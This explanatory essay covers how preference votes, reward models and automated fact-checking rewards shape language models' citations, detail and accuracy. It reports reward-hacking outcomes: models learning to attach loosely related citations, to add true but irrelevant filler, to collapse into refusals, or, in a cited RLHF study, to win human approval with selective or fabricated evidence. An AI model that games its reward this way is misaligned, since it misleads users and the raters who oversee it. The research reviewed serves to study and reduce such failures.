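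Every explanation in this experiment was truthful, so in the parts about sources, the answer that had sources was always the better one. Workers who read the passages carefully would have made the same choice as workers who only noticed that one answer had a list. The experiment shows that people can use honest information about sources, but it doesn't show what they would do if the worse answer came with a list of irrelevant passages. The sample was also small, with only 21 people, and six of them made 180 of the 300 comparisons.

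In their comments, some workers said they couldn't verify an answer's figures without citations. Others saw no need for sources when a question was a matter of opinion, such as which Marvel film is best. The comments also show that specific examples often made an answer seem more trustworthy, whether or not the examples were accurate.

### From votes to training

Developers can also use votes like these in preference training, to build a reward model, which is a program that predicts raters' choices. It commonly uses the same logistic function, but it scores each answer from its text instead of giving all of a language model's answers one score, as a ranking does. The developer adjusts the reward model until its scores fit the votes as closely as possible, then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly.

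If raters favour citations without checking them, the reward model will learn to do the same. As an illustration, with invented numbers, suppose that each extra citation adds 0.2 to an answer's score and that the two answers are equally accurate:

| Extra citations | Lead in score | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 55% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 65% |
| 5 | 1.0 | 73% |

Suppose that being right adds 0.5. A wrong answer with three extra citations would then score 0.1 higher than a right one and win about 52% of the time. Real raters probably don't give each extra citation equal weight, since five citations raised trust hardly more than one in the experiment by Ding and colleagues. If so, a language model would gain most by including at least one citation in every answer.

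Training a language model to raise these scores favours more citations, whether or not they support the claims, which can make citations a weaker sign of truth. Finding a page that supports a claim takes more work than attaching one that is loosely related. In Search Arena, the coefficients for the two kinds of citation were nearly the same, so a reward model that reproduced those votes would give almost no extra reward for finding a supporting page.

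Developers train models on data from Search Arena. Miroyan and colleagues list training among the data's purposes and give Olmo 3, an openly available model, as an example. We can't tell from this whether voters' preference for citations affected how Olmo 3 cites sources.

An older experiment shows that training on such votes can win approval without improving the answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained a small model using a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. People then had three minutes to check the model's answers about long texts. The share of answers they approved rose by 9.4 percentage points after the training, although the share of correct answers barely changed. Some of the model's arguments for wrong answers relied on selective or fabricated evidence.

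This evidence does not establish that commercial chatbots cite sources because raters like the look of citations. Visitors to a public website choose their own questions and can vote without checking anything, while a developer can pay raters to open every link or base the reward on whether the details pass a check. Citations also often come with better answers. In Search Arena, a version of one model that took in more web content won 63.9% of its contests, compared with 57.6% for the standard version. Longer searches usually produced more citations, so a reward for citations could lead a model to search more thoroughly.

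The outcome depends heavily on the raters. If a developer's raters voted like the researchers in SciArena, irrelevant citations would lower an answer's score, and the model would learn in training to leave them out.

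## Training a model on details that are checked

During training, a program can look up the claims in each answer and base the reward on what it finds, so developers don't have to depend on raters to notice a bad citation or a wrong date. This restores one of the conditions behind the verifiability approach, because the check has a good chance of exposing a false detail and lowering the reward.

### A reward for supported facts

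In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on about 4,000 questions that call for long factual answers. The model wrote four answers to each question. A program called VeriScore used a language model to check each claim in each answer, as in *FActScore*, but against web search results instead of Wikipedia. The training made the model more likely to give answers that scored above the average of the four, and less likely to give the others. VeriScore took about two minutes per answer, so the researchers rebuilt it to finish in under five seconds.

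Precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports, is the obvious reward, but it makes very short answers the safest. An answer with three facts, all supported, scores 100%, while one with 27 of 30 supported scores 90%, despite containing nine times as many supported facts. Once an answer is perfect, adding any claim that might fail lowers its expected score. Something like this happened in an early stage of training, when the researchers had the model imitate the most precise of its own answers. Precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but supported facts per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

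If training also rewards the number of supported facts, a model can earn reward for true facts that don't answer the question. When the researchers asked an early version who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

Their full reward therefore adds up accuracy, detail and relevance:

R = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μW

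F is the number of supported claims, and T is the total number of claims. W is 1 if a language model rates the answer above the untrained model's answer, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much the score depends on detail and relevance. An answer in the wrong format scores −1.

The accuracy term is precision with 1 added to the denominator, which prevents division by zero when an answer contains no claims. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that this also favours detail. The answer with three supported facts now scores 3/4, or 0.75, and the one with 27 out of 30 scores 27/31, or 0.87, which reverses their order under plain precision. Adding a claim raises the expected score whenever its chance of being supported is above the current score, F/(T + 1). A claim with an 80% chance would therefore raise the three-fact answer's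 expected score.

Each additional supported fact adds less to the detail term than the one before. The fourth adds about six times as much as the 28th. The relevance term is a fixed bonus, which the researchers set at 0.1 when they used it.

They tried several combinations and averaged the results over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often another model, GPT-4o, preferred the answer to the untrained model's:

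| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

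Rewarding accuracy alone did not make these answers less detailed, probably because of the added 1, but it did make them less relevant. Adding the detail term without the relevance term made them even less relevant. Chen and colleagues trained their main model with the accuracy and relevance terms but not the detail term. In its answers, the share of unsupported claims fell from 55.0% to 31.9%, supported claims rose by 23%, and GPT-4o rated the answers slightly more helpful than before. No human checked the claims or the helpfulness ratings.

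### Attempts to reproduce the gains

Amatya and colleagues retrained models with five such methods, but ran Chen and colleagues' method for only a tenth of the published training steps. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 points on general questions, while the number of supported claims fell slightly on both. A run that short neither confirms nor refutes the original gains.

Filler, meaning true claims that did not address the question, appeared in 36% of this model's biographies. The other methods that produced long answers led to filler at least as often, so the reward may not have caused it. But the reward was higher for biographies with more filler, which could encourage filler in a longer training run.

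Two of the other methods show how a model can learn to withhold detail. KnowRL gives 2 points for a right answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. If p is the chance of being right, answering earns 3p − 1 points on average, so declining scores higher whenever p is below two-thirds. In the reproduction, runs that skipped an initial training stage, or used the learning rate in the released code, collapsed into refusals. FAITH trains models on short answers. When Amatya and colleagues asked its model for biographies, the answers averaged only 0.6 claims but had the highest precision of any model's.

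Researchers have tried other ways to balance the two aims. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) bases the reward on whether the answer contains any error, and adds a separate penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Without that penalty, the model would be under severe pressure to be brief, since an answer with 27 supported facts out of 30 would count as a failure. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) starts with a reward for covering many points, which creates the opposite problem, and also requires each part of an answer to be both correct and necessary. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) lets the user set the level of accuracy, such as at least 80% correct, and trains the model to keep as much supported information as it can at that level.

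### How this compares with warning a suspect

The information protocol leads honest people to add checkable details, while liars mostly don't. A fact-checking reward can have a similar effect on single claims, because a claim the model has good information about will usually raise its score and a guess will usually lower it. In both cases, checking works only if something distinguishes true details from false ones before the check. That distinction comes from a person's memory of the event, or from a model's training, which represents some facts much better than others.

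However, an investigator who uses the protocol also asks for details, so a suspect who responds to the warning by saying almost nothing looks evasive. Precision doesn't reward a model for giving more details, so a model that says almost nothing scores well. The reward has to include something that encourages detail, such as the detail term or the added 1.

An honest suspect is sure about most of what he did last Tuesday, but a model may have only an 80% chance of being right about each of ten details. If the reward makes it leave out any detail with less than a 90% chance of being right, it will leave out all ten, about eight of which are true.

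A suspect holds back details because he expects someone to check this particular statement and fears being found out. Training involves no such fear. It changes the model before a user asks anything, so the model's caution doesn't depend on whether that user will check. But the caution may not carry over to subjects the training left out, whereas a suspect can apply a warning about checking to any question.

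### The right decade instead of the wrong day

A model that lacks an exact date can write "in the 1880s" instead of guessing a day or declining to answer. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, asked ChatGPT several times when the economist Mark Bils was born. It gave 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. He was born on 1 December 1958, so every answer had the right year but the wrong day and month.

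Their method samples several answers and has a model state the most specific thing the answers have in common, which in this case is "1958". They tested it on Google's PaLM 2 models, using questions with correct answers at several levels of precision. Counting the less precise answers as correct raised measured accuracy by about 5 points for ordinary responses and by nearly 20 for the combined ones. Accuracy also held up for obscure subjects, which suggests that the models had rough information about them where they lacked exact information. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that some of this may be guesswork, since a model could guess "Russia" as a birthplace from a Russian-sounding name alone.

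Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, added a statistical guarantee. They scored the certainty of each claim in an answer and deleted claims that scored below a threshold. To choose the threshold, they took answers whose errors were already known and found the lowest threshold that would remove every error from each one. With 99 such answers and a target of 80%, the method uses the 80th-lowest of these thresholds. After filtering, a new answer of the same kind has at least an 80% chance of containing no errors. On biographies by GPT-4, the share of error-free answers rose from about 30% to 80%, and the method kept most claims. The theory also allows claims to be made vaguer, but in practice the method only removed them.

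Later work makes uncertain claims less specific. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, group a model's sampled answers by similarity and write a claim broad enough to cover as many of them as needed for the required reliability. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, replace each doubtful claim with the most specific version for which the model's reported confidence is high enough. They measure the information in a claim by how far it narrows the possibilities. On a scale from 0 to 1, "born in London" scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28. When the same amount of information was kept, rewording claims left fewer errors than deleting them in all five models they tested.

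Readers may not always want the vaguer version. Goren and colleagues had a language model compare 100 pairs of answers, and it chose the vaguer, reworded answer in 58 and the original in 21. In the 20 pairs from GPT-5.2, the strongest model they tested, the original was chosen 12 times and the reworded answer only three. In many of those cases the two answers were about equally correct, so the rewording removed useful detail for little gain.

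Strong models also need less rewording. In *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to 11,705 claims by GPT-5.4. The share of supported claims rose from 92.3% to 98.7%. Their figures imply that the method deleted 620 claims and made only about 260 less specific, so most of the improvement came from deletion.

### Does an exact answer become a sign of truth?

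All of these methods edit or combine answers after a model has written them. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, instead trained four models to choose the right level of precision. They sampled 20 answers to each question about when and where famous people were born or died. If at least 16 agreed on a year but not on a day, they trained the model to give the year. If the samples agreed on nothing, they trained it to say it didn't know.

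They scored the results by how much a correct answer narrows down the date. An exact day earns 100 points, a year about 54, a decade 36 and a century 18. A wrong answer costs 100 points, and declining earns nothing. Under this rule, a model that is sure of the year should name a day only if its chance of being right is above 77%. The table gives average scores on dates. The middle column shows what happens if every answer is cut back to the same level, which was the century for LFM2.5 and the year for the others:

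| Model | Untrained | Same level for every answer | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 (1.2 billion parameters) | −73.5 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Ministral 3 (3 billion) | −23.8 | 15.0 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3.5 (9 billion) | 20.0 | 29.3 | 37.5 |
| Gemma 4 (31 billion) | −2.6 | 29.9 | 15.5 |

Training improved every model, but for Gemma, simply giving the year every time would have worked better. For LFM2.5 the two were about equal.

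Ellinger and Groh also come closest to measuring whether detail becomes a valid cue to truth again. On three other sets of questions, they compared the quarter of answers in which the untrained model had been least confident with the quarter in which it had been most confident. After training, all four models were more likely to make an answer less specific if confidence in it had been low. The effect ranged from barely noticeable to strong, with odds ratios from 1.31 to 11.26. If 10% of the high-confidence answers became less specific, an odds ratio of 1.31 would mean that 13% of the low-confidence ones did, and 11.26 would mean 56%.

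This training ties detail to the model's confidence, which is not the same as truth. If a model gives the same false date in all 20 samples, the training will reinforce that date. A direct test would measure how often exact answers are right before and after training, and how often the exact answers the model now withholds would have been right. The published accuracy figures are not enough, because they count a correct year as a correct answer, and a year is easier to get right than a day.

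For the three smaller models, exact answers probably became somewhat better evidence of truth after training. This is less certain for Gemma. On questions about other kinds of facts, the trained version often gave a wrong answer where the untrained version had declined to answer. This accounts for 916 of the 1,103 cases in which the untrained version did better. Training can therefore add one useful sign that a model doesn't know something while removing another, which is that it declines to answer.

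### Giving raters something to check with

Developers who still use human raters can change the task. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had online workers judge 1,918 single sentences from Gemini's answers. Working alone with a search engine, the workers were right 75.1% of the time. At about 25 sentences an hour, one person would need about 24 minutes to judge a ten-sentence answer. Taking the majority verdict on each sentence raised accuracy to 80.6%. An AI checker that searched the web was right 87.7% of the time.

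The researchers then had people judge only the 611 sentences on which the AI checker was less certain, and gave different groups different kinds of help. On the 280 sentences where the checker was least certain, people did best when they saw its search results and quotations from the pages it found. This help raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the checker's verdict was right, and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the checker's reasoning and verdicts helped people more when the verdict was right, but made them significantly less accurate when it was wrong. This resembles the experiments in which an explanation increased agreement with a model's wrong answers.

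When the AI checker judged most sentences and people with quotations judged the uncertain ones, overall accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the people had no help. Practice may explain part of that difference. In a later round, unaided raters from the same pool had improved from 75.1% to 82.7%, and combining their verdicts with the checker's gave 90.3%. By then the quotations no longer helped, and showing people the checker's verdicts, reasoning and confidence made them less accurate.

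Jain and colleagues did not compare single sentences with whole answers or vary the time allowed, so it is uncertain whether either change would help. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that AI raters with search tools reached the correct verdict on long factual answers more often than human raters did, and suggests that time limits and fatigue may have made the human raters less accurate.

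Careful human checking is expensive. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), three people judged each claim and recorded the page and passage they relied on, and two more settled difficult disagreements. This cost about $7.50 per claim, or $225 for an answer with 30 claims. Min and colleagues had paid about $4 to check a whole biography, but only against Wikipedia. When two other people relabelled 50 of the claims from the 2026 paper, all the verdicts agreed on 94% of them. But these two people saw the passage that the first group had chosen, so the agreement doesn't show that the first group had found the right evidence.

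Experts also find checking difficult. *DeepFact* (2026) tested experts on claims from long AI-written research reports, which often combine several sources. Working alone, the experts felt confident but were right only 60.8% of the time. They did much better when they reviewed an AI checker's verdicts and reasons, and better still with a stronger checker. The same kind of help had misled online workers in the Google DeepMind experiments, but they saw it only for sentences the checker was unsure about.

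### True details that fail the check

Automatic checkers sometimes reject true claims, which matters for training. Amatya and colleagues had two people label 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. Like *FActScore*, VeriScore counts a true claim as unsupported if it finds no evidence for it. If the same rates held for Chen and colleagues' main model, about four of the eleven claims marked unsupported in an average answer would be true.

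A model trained on these verdicts may therefore stop giving true details that are hard to find online. The verdicts also depend on the source used for checking. When the researchers checked biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of the web, precision fell by about 20 points for the methods that produced long answers.

VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, so a vague sentence about how widely people admired a botanist doesn't change the accuracy term. A model could fill an answer with such sentences without lowering that part of its score, much as a liar can fill an alibi with details that nobody can check, such as the smell of wet coats.
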